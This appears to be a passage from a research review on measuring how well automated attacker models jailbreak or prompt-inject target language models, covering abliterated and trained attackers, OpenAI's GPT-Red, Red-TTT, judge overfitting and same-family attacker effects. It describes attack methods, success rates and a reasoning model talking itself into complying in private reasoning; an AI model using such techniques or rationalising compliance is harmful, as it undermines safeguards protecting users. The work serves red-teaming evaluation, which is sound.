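Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 can be compared fairly safely because both faced the same attacker. Fable 5.1 looks less robust than either, but it faced a new attacker, which might have been more willing or more skilful. Franco acknowledges this and considers the size of the difference uncertain, but still argues that Fable 5.1 is less robust. One argument is that a better attacker should raise success about equally under every attack, whereas success rose eighteenfold under PAP and less than twofold under TAP.

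That argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker's reluctance lowers its success rate much more when it has only one attempt. Suppose a target resists 90% of requests completely and gives in to half of all valid attempts on the rest. An attacker that makes a valid attempt only 10% of the time would succeed on 0.5% of requests in one attempt and 6.4% in twenty. A fully willing attacker would succeed on 5% in one attempt and 10% in twenty. Replacing the first attacker with the second would therefore raise success tenfold with one attempt but less than twofold with twenty, against the same target. These numbers are invented, and nothing shows that Franco's first attacker was that reluctant, but the change of attacker could still have caused the uneven increase.

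Franco also argues that a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target look safer, yet TAP's success rate on child safety requests nearly halved, from 10.2% to 5.5%. Abliterated models can refuse some topics more than others, so the new attacker might have been more willing overall but less willing to write these attacks. However, PAP's success rate in the same category rose from 0.1% to 4.6%, which suggests that the attacker did write them. A change in scoring is a more likely explanation. In the first round, a separate model scored replies during TAP. In the second, the attacker scored them itself, and replies that it failed to flag never reached the final judges. The judges upheld 94% of the replies the attacker flagged, against 60% for Fable 5, so it seems to have been the stricter scorer and may have missed some real successes. As Franco says, testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker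 would settle the question.

Other evaluators share this concern but choose different attackers. *AMT-X* (2026), a multi-turn study of six targets, warns that when the attacker's own content filters block its messages, the result looks the same as if the target had resisted. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its attacker, partly because the model's filters don't stop it from writing attack messages. Relaxing a filter leaves the model's safety training in place, though, and when Hagendorff and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as an attacker, it often stopped attacking after its first success.

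### Abliterated attackers over several turns

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether removing refusals makes a model a better attacker. The Microsoft study is mainly about training attackers, but it also tests several uncensored models for comparison. Every attacker targeted GPT-4.1, either with a single message or in a conversation of up to five turns, and a separate classifier judged the replies. The original models' success rates in the table were calculated by subtracting the reported improvements from the trained versions' rates.

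| Attacker | Single message, AdvBench / HarmBench | Up to five turns, AdvBench / HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 23.3% / 33.0% | 59.1% / 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusals removed by further training | 22.5% / 25.5% | 52.5% / 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 15.8% / 29.0% | 27.5% / 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 14.1% / 14.0% | 10.8% / 13.5% |

The abliterated Llama model did worse than an original Qwen model of similar size in all four columns. It also gained nothing from having more turns, whereas both original Qwen models did much better in conversations. One would expect this from an attacker that can write a harmful message but can't adapt to the target's replies. But the result doesn't show whether abliteration helped or hurt, because Llama and Qwen models differ in many ways and there is no comparison with an original Llama-3.1-8B, which might have done even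 worse.

The two versions of Qwen2.5-14B make a cleaner comparison, although the modified version lost its refusals through further training, not abliteration. The original did slightly better in every column, though each difference is small enough on its own to be chance. The percentages fit test sets of about 120 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. With 200 requests, sampling alone would produce a gap of about the size of that between 60% and 55%.

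Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is necessary but not sufficient for a good attacker. Their results support the claim that it isn't sufficient better than the claim that it's necessary. The original Qwen2.5-14B kept its safety training and still succeeded on about 60% of requests, so removing refusals can't be necessary for every model, though it might be for some. The original Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, succeeded on almost nothing, and the researchers say such models often recognise the task as adversarial and censor themselves. Removing refusals could improve an attacker like that a lot, but the gain would depend heavily on the particular edit, since Young's edits to the smaller Qwen3.5-4B left between 18% and 74% of prompts refused.

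The instructions may also have held the uncensored models back. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to be uncensored succeeded on about 12% of requests in ordinary multi-turn conversations, but on 46% of AdvBench and 36% of HarmBench requests when it followed the Crescendo method. An uncensored attacker can therefore score poorly because it lacks a good plan, even if it could carry one out.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that attackers often answered the harmful request themselves during multi-turn training. Some unlocked models in the attacker-target grid made the same mistake. Abliteration could encourage it for the same reason as unlocking. Counting how often the original and abliterated versions of an attacker make this mistake would show whether it does.

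### One base model in three forms

A study could separate these effects by using one base model as the attacker in its original, unlocked and abliterated forms, with the same brief, targets, judge and number of attempts for each. No published study seems to do this. The main results from Bullwinkel and colleagues include an original and a retrained version of one model and an abliterated version of another. Rahman and colleagues suggest, as future work, a related experiment that would vary the attacker and measure both how often it produces a usable attack and how often its attacks succeed.

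Counting valid attempts matters because abliteration can raise an attacker's success rate while making it less skilful. Suppose the original model makes a valid attempt 20% of the time and succeeds on 2% of all attempts, while the abliterated version makes a valid attempt 80% of the time and succeeds on 4%. The overall success rate has doubled, but the success rate among valid attempts has fallen from 10% to 5%. If abliteration had removed refusals without reducing skill, the overall rate would have reached 8%. This reasoning assumes that the requests the original refused were no harder than the others, which the evaluator could check by comparing the two versions only on requests that both attempted.

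The study should test several abliterated edits of the same model, because any one edit could turn out unusually well or badly. Detecting small differences would also take far more requests than most jailbreak tests use. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 60% and 55%, the study would need about 1,500 requests for each version of the attacker, or somewhat fewer if it compared the versions request by request. With 200 requests per version, it would usually detect a difference of about 14 percentage points, which should be enough to tell whether an attacker that had refused most of its briefs became much more effective once it stopped refusing.

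## Attackers trained for the task

Removing a model's refusals doesn't improve its skill at attacking, and may reduce it somewhat. Developers can also train a model to attack by rewarding it whenever it jailbreaks a target. The resulting attacker can be far stronger than one would expect from its general benchmark scores.

### GPT-Red and the model it came from

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained from GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues built it to measure the robustness of OpenAI's models and to produce attacks that later models could learn to resist. GPT-Red learned through self-play against a group of defenders that trained at the same time. It earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their task.

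GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. In a typical prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, and the main comparisons with other attackers all concern prompt injection. These comparisons show how much training can improve an attacker, but not how often GPT-Red would jailbreak a particular model.

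In one comparison, Wallace and colleagues reused scenarios from a public 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. They report that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could test drafts on the target first. GPT-Red had the same access and did better still.

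Some of GPT-Red's 71-point lead over humans may therefore come from rehearsal rather than training. GPT-5.5 is a fairer comparison when it could also rehearse. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of trial attacks, and it tended to run more trial attacks. Safety training could still explain part of GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5, since it may have led GPT-5.5 to decline or soften some attacks.

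The human figure of 13% is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's announcement gives it as a share of scenarios, while the paper compares average success rates. If the figure is an average over many people's attacks, the share of scenarios that at least one person broke could be much higher. People may also think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, according to the paper.

In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak data in ten new scenarios. Both attackers could move between scenarios and apply what they had learned, and each made three runs. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red succeeded on harder ones. An evaluator who had only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that the agent was safe in the remaining scenarios.

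### When more attempts stop helping

GPT-5.5 could learn from the target's replies only by keeping them in its context. Its weights stayed the same throughout the test, as they do for most attackers. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) changed the attacker's weights during the attack. After each group of attempts, an update makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that came closest to working. The attacker returns to its original weights before each new request.

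The researchers gave each updating attacker and an unchanging copy of it 120 attempts at each of 200 HarmBench requests. Updating raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4% across three starting attackers and four targets. The rate rose in all twelve combinations, by 9 to 23 percentage points.

The table shows two of the starting attackers. Qwen2.5-7B has had no training in attacks. Jailbreak-R1 (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the same model after training to write jailbreaks.

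| Target | Qwen2.5-7B, unchanging | Qwen2.5-7B, updating | Jailbreak-R1, unchanging | Jailbreak-R1, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49% | 66% | 64.5% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% | 47.5% | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27% | 44% | 58.5% | 76.5% |
| Average | 38% | 57% | 61% | 79% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks much more robust than Llama-3-8B in the first column, but the two are level in the last. All four columns use the same requests and number of attempts, so the ranking depends on how the attacker learned.

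Hu and colleagues tested whether more attempts would close the gap for the unchanging attacker, allowing Qwen2.5-7B up to 2,048 attempts per request against Llama-3-8B. It needed about 17 times as many attempts as the updating attacker to reach the same 66% success rate. Most of the requests still unbroken at that point probably had a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

The 17-fold increase in attempts reduced the share of unbroken requests only from 51% to 34%. If failures kept falling along the same power law, halving the 34% would take a further increase of more than 100-fold. When the curve is this flat, it is easy to mistake the measured success rate for the target's true vulnerability.

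The flattening comes from the attacker. An attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance of jailbreaking the target on a certain request at each attempt has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 120 attempts. If it learns from near misses and its chance per attempt rises to 1 in 50 after the first 60, it has about a 70% chance of succeeding in the other 60, against the same target. An attacker that doesn't learn would probably succeed eventually too, because a language model gives some small probability to almost any prompt, but few evaluators could wait that long.

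The test with 2,048 attempts covers one attacker and one target, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that its figure of 17 holds elsewhere. Their method also seems sensitive to changes in its design. On the same pair of models, they tried eight variants, each with one part changed, and all scored between 46% and 56%, close to the unchanging attacker's 49%. If they chose the final version partly for its result on this pair, its 66% slightly overstates how well the method works. Such a choice would not explain the gains in the other eleven combinations.

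Giving the attacker feedback in its context worked much less well than updating it. With Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker, PAIR and TAP scored between 4% and 19% on the four targets, well below plain repetition. By contrast, OpenAI's helpful-only model had done better when it revised its attacks than when it made separate attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model may be bad at using a long history to work out what to try next.

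### Whether training can make up for size

A small attacker is cheap to run, so it would be useful to know whether training can make it as effective as a larger one without that training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an NVIDIA paper from April 2026, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to write attacks for any goal described in plain language. It tested the model on goals from its training and on new ones, such as getting a target to write code that imports packages that don't exist.

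| Attacker | Goals used in training | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Trained version with the best validation score | 85% | 29.35% |
| Another trained version | not given | 37.8% |

The paper compares the trained model only with the same model before training. It includes no larger attacker and leaves the effect of model size to future work, so it can't show whether training brought the small model level with larger ones. Most of the improvement was on familiar goals. Training multiplied the odds of success on those by about 11, but on new goals by only 1.6, or by 2.3 for the other trained version.

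The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the scoring also changed. A model judge scored attacks on the familiar goals, while programs that look for fixed patterns scored the new ones. The researchers found replies containing code that these programs failed to recognise. On some new goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because their instructions no longer matched what the program was checking for.

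*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the question of size. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to attack two larger models, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b, using requests about weapons and illegal drugs. They trained the attackers on eight requests and tested them on 39 others. With the best training method, an average of 60.0% of single attempts succeeded against Gemma and 62.8% against gpt-oss.

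Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that an untrained Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on almost no requests against GPT-4.1, partly because it censored itself. Their study used different targets, requests and scoring, and some of the improvement must come from reduced self-censorship. Still, a model with 9 billion parameters can evidently learn to jailbreak targets several times its size. Neither study ran a larger untrained attacker on the same requests, so it is unknown whether the trained model would match one.

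The result also depends heavily on how the training goes. Burzyński and colleagues compared three methods and tested each with three separate runs.

| Training method | Gemma-4-31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the target | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Against easier versions of the target first | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| With a reward based on an easier version | 60.0% | 62.8% |

Gemma looks far more robust than gpt-oss to the attackers in the first row, but only slightly more robust to those in the third. Two of the three runs behind the 7.0% had almost no success, so an evaluator who trained only one attacker this way could easily have reported that Gemma was nearly unbreakable.

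Training doesn't always remove refusals either. When the researchers trained each attacker on a single request, the method in the third row largely failed, and many of the attackers were still refusing the task at the end. The researchers then repeated one of these experiments with attackers that no longer refused, and only one run in three had any success. Calling an attacker "trained", like calling it "abliterated", therefore doesn't establish that it will attempt the task or succeed at it.

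### Overfitting to targets and judges

An attacker learns whatever earned it rewards in training, and may overfit to the quirks of particular targets. If it then fails against a new model, the low score again reflects the attacker as much as the target, so training would have changed the cause of the original problem without solving it.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that an attacker trained against fixed opponents improved mainly against the defender it had practised on and did worse against others, though they don't show the data. Guo and colleagues gave Jailbreak-R1 extra training against Llama-2-7B, which raised its success against that model by 3.8% and lowered it by 4.3% against Llama-3-8B. Success also rose against two other models. The test used 200 requests, so changes of 3.8% and 4.3% could be due to chance.

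There is clearer evidence that GPT-Red can handle new scenarios than that it can handle new targets. Its training opponents included OpenAI's most robust models up to GPT-5.5, and the paper doesn't say whether GPT-5.1, the target in the 84% result, was one of them. The researchers did replay attacks from its training against GPT versions it had not trained against, and these attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

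Replaying old attacks doesn't test whether the attacker can adapt. In another experiment, an early version of the attacker trained against nine defenders, and the attacks it found for one often failed on the others. The researchers take this as a sign that the attacker was tailoring its approach to each defender rather than overfitting. A good attacker might write attacks that work on only one model and still find new ones for the next, so an evaluator has to let it generate new attacks against each new model to test whether it can adapt.

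The closest thing to such a test was an attack on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Another company, Andon Labs, built the agent, and GPT-Red had incomplete information about the system. After practice runs in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the live agent, including changing a price and cancelling another customer's order. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, although it comes from a single agent.

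GPT-5.6 is a less helpful case because it learned from GPT-Red's attacks during its own training. GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack comes in a chat message, according to Wallace and colleagues. The low figure shows that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but it may not show much about its resistance to other attackers.

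Other results suggest that 0.05% is a poor guide to GPT-5.6's general robustness. The researchers held out the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, along with whole types of task, and tested GPT-5.6 on those. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of them, depending on the set. These tests were harder and used a different kind of injection, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, but competitors had written them for older models.

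In OpenAI's training runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as a defender learned to resist, then recovered when the attacker found another approach. A low score measured during one of those dips would have made the defender seem more robust than it was. GPT-5.6's low score could be misleading in the same way. Training GPT-Red further against it would show whether the success rate recovers.

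For jailbreaks, the best evidence of transfer comes from Jailbreak-R1. It dates from June 2025, before gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were released, so it can't have been trained against either. It still beat the untrained Qwen2.5-7B by 19.5 points on gpt-oss-20b and 31.5 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 120 attempts each. On a single attempt, its lead averaged less than 5 points across the four targets (10.1% against 5.5%). Most of its advantage seems to come from trying a wider variety of attacks, which Guo and colleagues trained it to do.

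This attacker's advantage carries over between studies better than its published success rates do, so readers can't expect a trained attacker's score from one paper to recur in another. Guo and colleagues report 58.5% against Llama-3-8B, apparently with up to five attempts. Hu and colleagues found that the same attacker succeeded on 6.0% of requests in one attempt. At that rate, five independent attempts would succeed on at most 27%. Both studies used HarmBench and its classifier, but Hu and colleagues also required replies to pass a check for refusal phrases, and other settings may have differed.

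An attacker that overfits to a judge learns to get replies that the judge wrongly counts as harmful, so the target looks less robust than it is. Overfitting to a target has the opposite effect on the score. In an early NVIDIA experiment, the malware detector only checked whether a reply contained code, so the attacker learned to make vague requests that produced ordinary code. The researchers found no significant cases of this in the main version, which used a different rubric for each goal.

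Red-TTT is exposed to the same risk because the HarmBench classifier was used both to guide its updates and to compute its final score. Hu and colleagues therefore had an independent Gemini judge rescore some of the replies, and the updating attacker still scored higher than the fixed one. The advantage is probably real, although it might not be 16.5 points with another judge. Burzyński and colleagues' success rates need the same kind of check because they also used one judge for both purposes, gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of their targets.

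Red-TTT starts over for each request and target and is meant to adapt to the model under test, so overfitting to that model isn't much of an objection. Hu and colleagues nevertheless report that its prompts kept their advantage on models it had not attacked.

The transfer results suggest that a trained attacker usually still outperforms the untrained version on unfamiliar tasks, but by less than on familiar ones. Because a trained attacker can overfit, its failures on new targets are less trustworthy than its successes. If it breaks a new target and an independent judge agrees, the weakness is real regardless of how the attacker learned to find it. After a failure, the evaluator should let the attacker train against that target before crediting the target's defences.

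### General ability does not cap a trained attacker

None of the attackers in the grid by Panfilov and colleagues had special training in attacks, and among them general ability predicts success well. It seems to be a much poorer predictor when only some attackers have had that training.

Qwen2.5-7B's average success rate in the table above rose from 38% to 79% with jailbreak training and updates during the test. On the median capability-gap curve, an untrained attacker would have to improve from 0.40 to about 0.65 on MMLU-Pro to gain as much, which would put it above every attacker in the grid. This conversion is rough because the slope comes from different targets and fewer attempts. Nobody has reported how the training changed the model's MMLU-Pro score, but the training is unlikely to have raised it by close to 25 points.

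GPT-Red fits the same explanation. It probably has about the same general ability as GPT-5.5, the model it came from, so a capability-gap calculation would predict similar success for both. GPT-Red did clearly better. A target that outscores every available attacker on a general exam may therefore be less safe than the curve implies.

General ability could still matter a lot among trained attackers. A weaker model than GPT-5.5 might have learned less from the same training. A study could test this by giving attackers of several sizes the same training and running them against the same targets. If the larger ones still succeeded much more often, the curve would need an extra term for training but would keep much of its slope.

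### Who can run these attackers

Outsiders can repeat much of the work on small attackers. Hu and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Burzyński and colleagues have published their code, and the trained Jailbreak-R1 model is also available. Red-TTT can attack a closed model because it needs only the target's replies, but the attacker's weights must be open so that the evaluator can update them. The NVIDIA paper describes its method in detail and uses models that anyone can download, although the researchers don't plan to release their data.

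GPT-Red is for internal use only. Wallace and colleagues say this keeps its malicious skills away from people who would misuse them, which is a reasonable concern. But it also means that nobody outside OpenAI can check the 84% figure or test GPT-Red against another developer's model. Few outside groups could build a substitute, because training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the corresponding stage for OpenAI's recent production models.

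OpenAI could run GPT-Red against an open-weight model and publish the success rate. Other groups could then run their own attackers on that model, in the same scenarios and with the same number of attempts, to see how far behind GPT-Red those attackers are.

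## Attackers and targets from the same model family

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and tested it mostly against other GPT models, so most of its published results come from same-family pairs. A developer can most easily obtain its own models as attackers, and an outside group that works with one open-weight family may use a large model from that family to attack a small one. If being in the same family itself raises or lowers the attack success rate, the score poorly predicts how the target would do against an unrelated attacker of equal skill.

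### What relatives share

Models in the same family are usually trained on much of the same text and on similar examples of good and bad answers. An attacker might therefore be good at predicting which prompts a target from the same family will accept. If the attacker would treat a wording as harmless, a target with similar training probably would too. The attacker doesn't need to be told which model it is attacking.

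Shared training could also make the attacker less effective. If that training covered little about some type of attack, the target may be vulnerable to it, but the attacker won't try it. Developers also train new models to resist attacks written by their older models, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red. The target may then resist attacks from its own model family better than attacks from other models.

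Shared refusals can make an attacker from the target's model family look better than an unrelated attacker that refuses just as often and writes equally good prompts. Suppose a target would give in on 40 of 100 requests if the attacker were fully willing, but each attacker refuses 30 of them. If the unrelated attacker's refusals fall at random, it loses 12 of the 40 successes, and the measured rate is 28%. The same-family attacker might refuse only requests that the target would have resisted anyway, which leaves its rate at 40%. Excluding the refused requests doesn't remove the difference, since the rates become 40% for the unrelated attacker and 57% for the same-family one.

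### Self-attack and self-jailbreaking

In a self-attack, the same model is both attacker and target. The two copies have separate instructions, and the target sees only the attacker's messages. Researchers at Scale AI reported in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz and colleagues, 2025) that a model can jailbreak a copy of itself. *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) reported a similar finding.

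In the early PAIR experiments, attacks on Vicuna-13B succeeded almost every time when Vicuna-13B was also the attacker, but GCG, which uses no attacker model, did about as well. Vicuna was easy to jailbreak by almost any method, so this result doesn't show that using the same model as attacker and target helped.

Some researchers also use "self-jailbreaking" for cases where a reasoning model receives a harmful request, produces an excuse for answering it in its private reasoning, and then complies. This involves one model in one conversation, with no attacker. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of a model's reasoning can determine whether it refuses. An evaluator can measure this behaviour by sending requests directly and reading the reasoning. The result reflects only how the model behaves as a target, whereas a self-attack score also reflects its ability as an attacker.

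The self-rewriting attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested is best treated as a self-attack in which the model also serves as a judge.

### Why the raw rates mislead

The simplest test, comparing an attacker's success on its own family with its success on other families, is confounded by differences in how hard the targets are to break. An attacker from a family with weak safety training would seem to have an advantage against related models because they are easier targets. Comparing different attackers on one target removes this confound, but if the related attacker is also the most capable, its skill will look like an effect of belonging to the same family.

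In the medical study by Sheoran and Hao, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got unsafe replies from a copy of itself on 49.4% of second turns, while GPT-4o-mini got them from the same target on 28.3%. Claude may be especially good at exploiting its own model's weaknesses, or it may just be a much better attacker in general.

In the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, an uncensored GPT-4o did far worse against GPT-4.1 in ordinary conversations than an original Qwen2.5-14B did. Sharing a developer with the target evidently wasn't enough to make GPT-4o a good attacker. The shared developer might still have helped a little, because an unrelated model with GPT-4o's weaknesses could have done even worse.

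### A two-by-two estimate

One way to separate these influences is to give each its own term:

logit(ASR) = attacker strength − target resistance + family effect.

The family effect is zero unless the attacker and target come from the same model family. A positive effect means that sharing a family raises the attacker's success rate. An effect of 0.5 would raise a 20% success rate to 29%, and an effect of −0.5 would lower it to 13%.

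With one attacker and one target from each of two families, there are four pairs. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Target from family A | Target from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker from family A | 18% | 50% |
| Attacker from family B | 3% | 27% |

Attacker A succeeds much less often against targets from its own family than against those from the other family, while attacker B succeeds much more often against its own. On average, attacks succeed on 22.5% of requests when the attacker and target share a family and 26.5% when they don't, which suggests that sharing a family makes attacks slightly less effective.

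The logits give the opposite answer. They are −1.52 for A on A, −0.99 for B on B, 0 for A on B, and −3.48 for B on A. Adding the related pairs and subtracting the unrelated ones leaves

(−1.52 − 0.99) − (0 − 3.48) = 0.97.

Each attacker and each target appears once among the related pairs and once among the unrelated pairs. Differences in attacker strength and target resistance therefore cancel, leaving twice the family effect. Half of 0.97 is about 0.48, so sharing a family multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6. Without this effect, the attackers in the two related pairs would have succeeded on about 12% and 19% of requests instead of 18% and 27%. The raw averages don't show the effect because the strong attacker, A, shares a family with a target that is hard to break.

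Applying the same method to the comparison between Claude and GPT-4o-mini would also require both attackers' results against GPT-4o-mini. Claude's lead against the Claude target is 0.91 on the logit scale, and the estimated family effect would be zero if Claude had the same lead against GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini succeeded against itself on 30% of turns, for instance, Claude would need to succeed on about 51%. A lower rate for Claude would mean that sharing a model family with the target helped the attacker, and a higher rate would mean that it hurt.

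Four attacker-target pairs give only the average effect for the two families. Adding an attacker from a third family would give a separate estimate for each. Suppose that in the invented example this attacker succeeds on 8% of requests against target A and 28% against target B. The gap between the two targets is then about the same for it as for attacker A (1.50 and 1.52 logits), so attacker A gains nothing from attacking a target in its own family. The gap for attacker B is about 1 logit larger, so all of the average effect comes from family B. An average of zero could also result from an advantage in one family and a disadvantage in the other.

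The estimate also requires a lot of data. With 100 requests per cell, the 95% confidence interval in the example runs from about −0.2 to 1.2, so even a 1.6-fold increase in the odds could be due to chance. About two thirds of the uncertainty comes from the cell with a 3% success rate, because a handful of successes gives a very imprecise logit. An evaluator would need about 420 requests per cell for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, or fewer if using the same requests in every cell made the errors partly cancel. Choosing pairs with success rates closer to 50% would also make the estimate more precise.

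### False family effects

The method assumes that attacker strength and target resistance are additive on the logit scale. When they aren't, the four cells can show a family effect where there is none.

The number of attempts alone can create an apparent family effect. For example, suppose that none of the models are related, and that a strong attacker's single attempts succeed 10% of the time on an easy target and 1% on a hard one, while a weak attacker's succeed 1% and 0.1% of the time. After 25 independent attempts, the strong attacker succeeds on 93% of requests against the easy target and 22% against the hard one, and the weak attacker on 22% and 2.5%. Labeling the strong attacker and the easy target as one family and the other two models as another makes the formula give a family effect of about +0.7. Pairing the strong attacker with the hard target instead gives −0.7. An evaluator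 could therefore report that a shared family doubles or halves the odds of a jailbreak when it has no effect.

Differences in slope between targets, like those in the attacker-target grid, cause the same error. If two targets had slopes of 1 and 2.5, and the attackers scored 0.40 and 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, the estimate would be about 0.7 too high or too low.

Both errors disappear if the two attackers are equally strong, because the attempts and the slopes then have no difference in strength to distort. An evaluator should match the attackers as closely as possible, ideally by their success against several unrelated targets rather than by their exam scores.

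Matching won't remove every false effect, because some attacks suit some targets better than others. *RedTWIZ* (2025), a paper on automated red teaming, cites earlier results in which GCG succeeded on 34.5% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% against the larger Llama 3.3 70B, while PAIR's success rate rose from 18.7% to 36%. Both targets are Llama models, so being related to Llama can't explain the reversal. Yet treating GCG and PAIR as two attackers in the two-by-two formula gives an apparent family effect of 0.92, which would multiply the odds by about 2.5. This calculation, which isn't in *RedTWIZ*, gives an idea of how large an effect the fit between a method and a target can produce.

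A single table with an estimate of 0.5 or even 0.9 is therefore weak evidence of a family effect. An effect with the same sign across several families and attack methods would be more convincing.

### Qwen and Llama in the large grid

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, the 2025 version of the study by Panfilov and colleagues, is the most promising source of evidence on family effects because its attackers and targets both include Qwen2.5 and Llama models. However, it gives no estimate of a family effect for Qwen or Llama. Its equations contain no term for family, and it shows results for individual pairs as heatmaps without comparing related and unrelated pairs. The shading of a few heatmap cells is not enough to infer an effect.

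Someone with the underlying success rates could easily calculate the same-family effect by averaging the logits for Qwen attackers on Qwen targets and for Llama attackers on Llama targets, then subtracting the averages for the two mixed groups. Attacker-target pairs with no successes would need a small correction, such as adding half a success and half a failure.

A single table of four cells would give an imprecise estimate, since the grid used only 50 requests per pair. With success rates around 30% in all four cells, the margin would be about 0.6 either way. Using five attackers and five targets from each family would reduce the margin from sampling to about 0.12, but some attackers may happen to work better against particular targets, and this variation would widen the margin.

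The subtraction would cancel two known distortions in the grid. The Llama 2 models are unusually hard to break, which makes Llama attackers look weaker against their own family, but Qwen attackers face the same Llama 2 targets, so this effect cancels. Unlocking also weakened instruction-following in two of the Qwen2.5 attackers while barely affecting Llama-3.3-70B. If that made the Qwen models worse attackers, it presumably did so against both families, so it cancels too.

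An alternative is to check whether related attackers do better than each target's fitted line predicts. This uses every attacker in the grid and allows each target its own slope. It would understate the family effect, because the related attackers are included in the fit. If five of the 22 attackers were related to a target, and they had about the same range of capability as the rest, the line's intercept would absorb 5/22, or 23%, of the effect.

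Even a precise answer would apply only to one kind of same-family pair. Panfilov and colleagues removed most of the attackers' refusals but left the targets' safety training in place, so none of their pairs is strictly a self-attack. For example, an unlocked Qwen2.5-7B shares the original Qwen2.5-7B's knowledge and most of its weights, but not its tendency to refuse. A family effect in their results would therefore mostly reflect how well the attacker can predict the target, and wouldn't include the effect of overlap between the two models' refusals. Panfilov and colleagues also urge caution in comparing results across model families.

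### Four related pairs of reasoning models

The study by Hagendorff and colleagues left the attackers' safety training in place, so its results include the effect of shared refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked itself in one pairing, and in three others the attacker and target came from the same developer. The attackers' instructions described the target only as a "large language model", so an attacker wasn't told when the target was the same model or a related one. Any advantage would have had to come from similar training, or from the attacker recognising something in the target's replies.

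The appendix plots the results for each pair but describes only some of them in the text. A pair's success rate can be no higher than the lower of the attacker's and the target's pooled rates. The last column is calculated from those pooled rates and does not appear in the paper.

| Related pair | Attacker's rate, all targets | Target's rate, all attackers | Highest possible rate for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
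| Gemini 2.5 Flash on itself | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Grok 3 Mini on Grok 3 | 87% | not given | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B on Qwen3 30B | 13% | 71% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The firmest result comes from the Qwen pair, where Qwen3 235B was not the best attacker against Qwen3 30B even though they belong to the same family. Over the whole experiment, Qwen3 30B produced maximum-harm replies on 50 of the 70 requests. Qwen3 235B got such replies on at most nine, so the three unrelated attackers must have got them on at least 41 between them. At least one of those three therefore succeeded on 14 or more requests, which is 20% of the total, compared with no more than 13% for Qwen3 235B.

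Sharing a model family with the target could still have helped Qwen3 235B. All nine of its successes could have been against Qwen3 30B, which would be a strong family effect in a very weak attacker, but they could equally have all been against the other eight targets. Its peak scores were low against every target, so a large advantage against Qwen3 30B is less likely, though a modest one is still possible.

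Any advantage DeepSeek-R1 had from attacking a model in its own family would have been hard to detect, because DeepSeek-V3 was so easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek-V3 refused in only 4.18% of its replies, the lowest rate of the nine targets, compared with 50.18% for Claude 4 Sonnet. All the attackers except Qwen3 235B had high average peak scores against it, often near the top of the scale.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also reached high peaks, but the researchers single out Grok 3 Mini and DeepSeek-R1, not Gemini itself, for their peaks against the Gemini target. This is weak evidence against a large self-attack advantage, and it's hard to interpret because Gemini tended to stop after the first harmful answer. An attacker that predicted the target's weaknesses perfectly but stopped early could still have had a lower peak than a more persistent attacker based on a different model.

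For Grok 3, the same list includes Grok 3 Mini, from the same family, and DeepSeek-R1, from a different one. These two were also the strongest attackers overall, so we would expect them on the list even if model family had no effect.

None of the four pairs is clear evidence that using an attacker from the target's own family helps or hurts. The rates for all 36 pairs would allow a proper estimate, especially one based on the average score or the turn on which each conversation first reached a high score. Those measures are less likely than peak scores to reach the top of the scale.

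### Judges from the target's family

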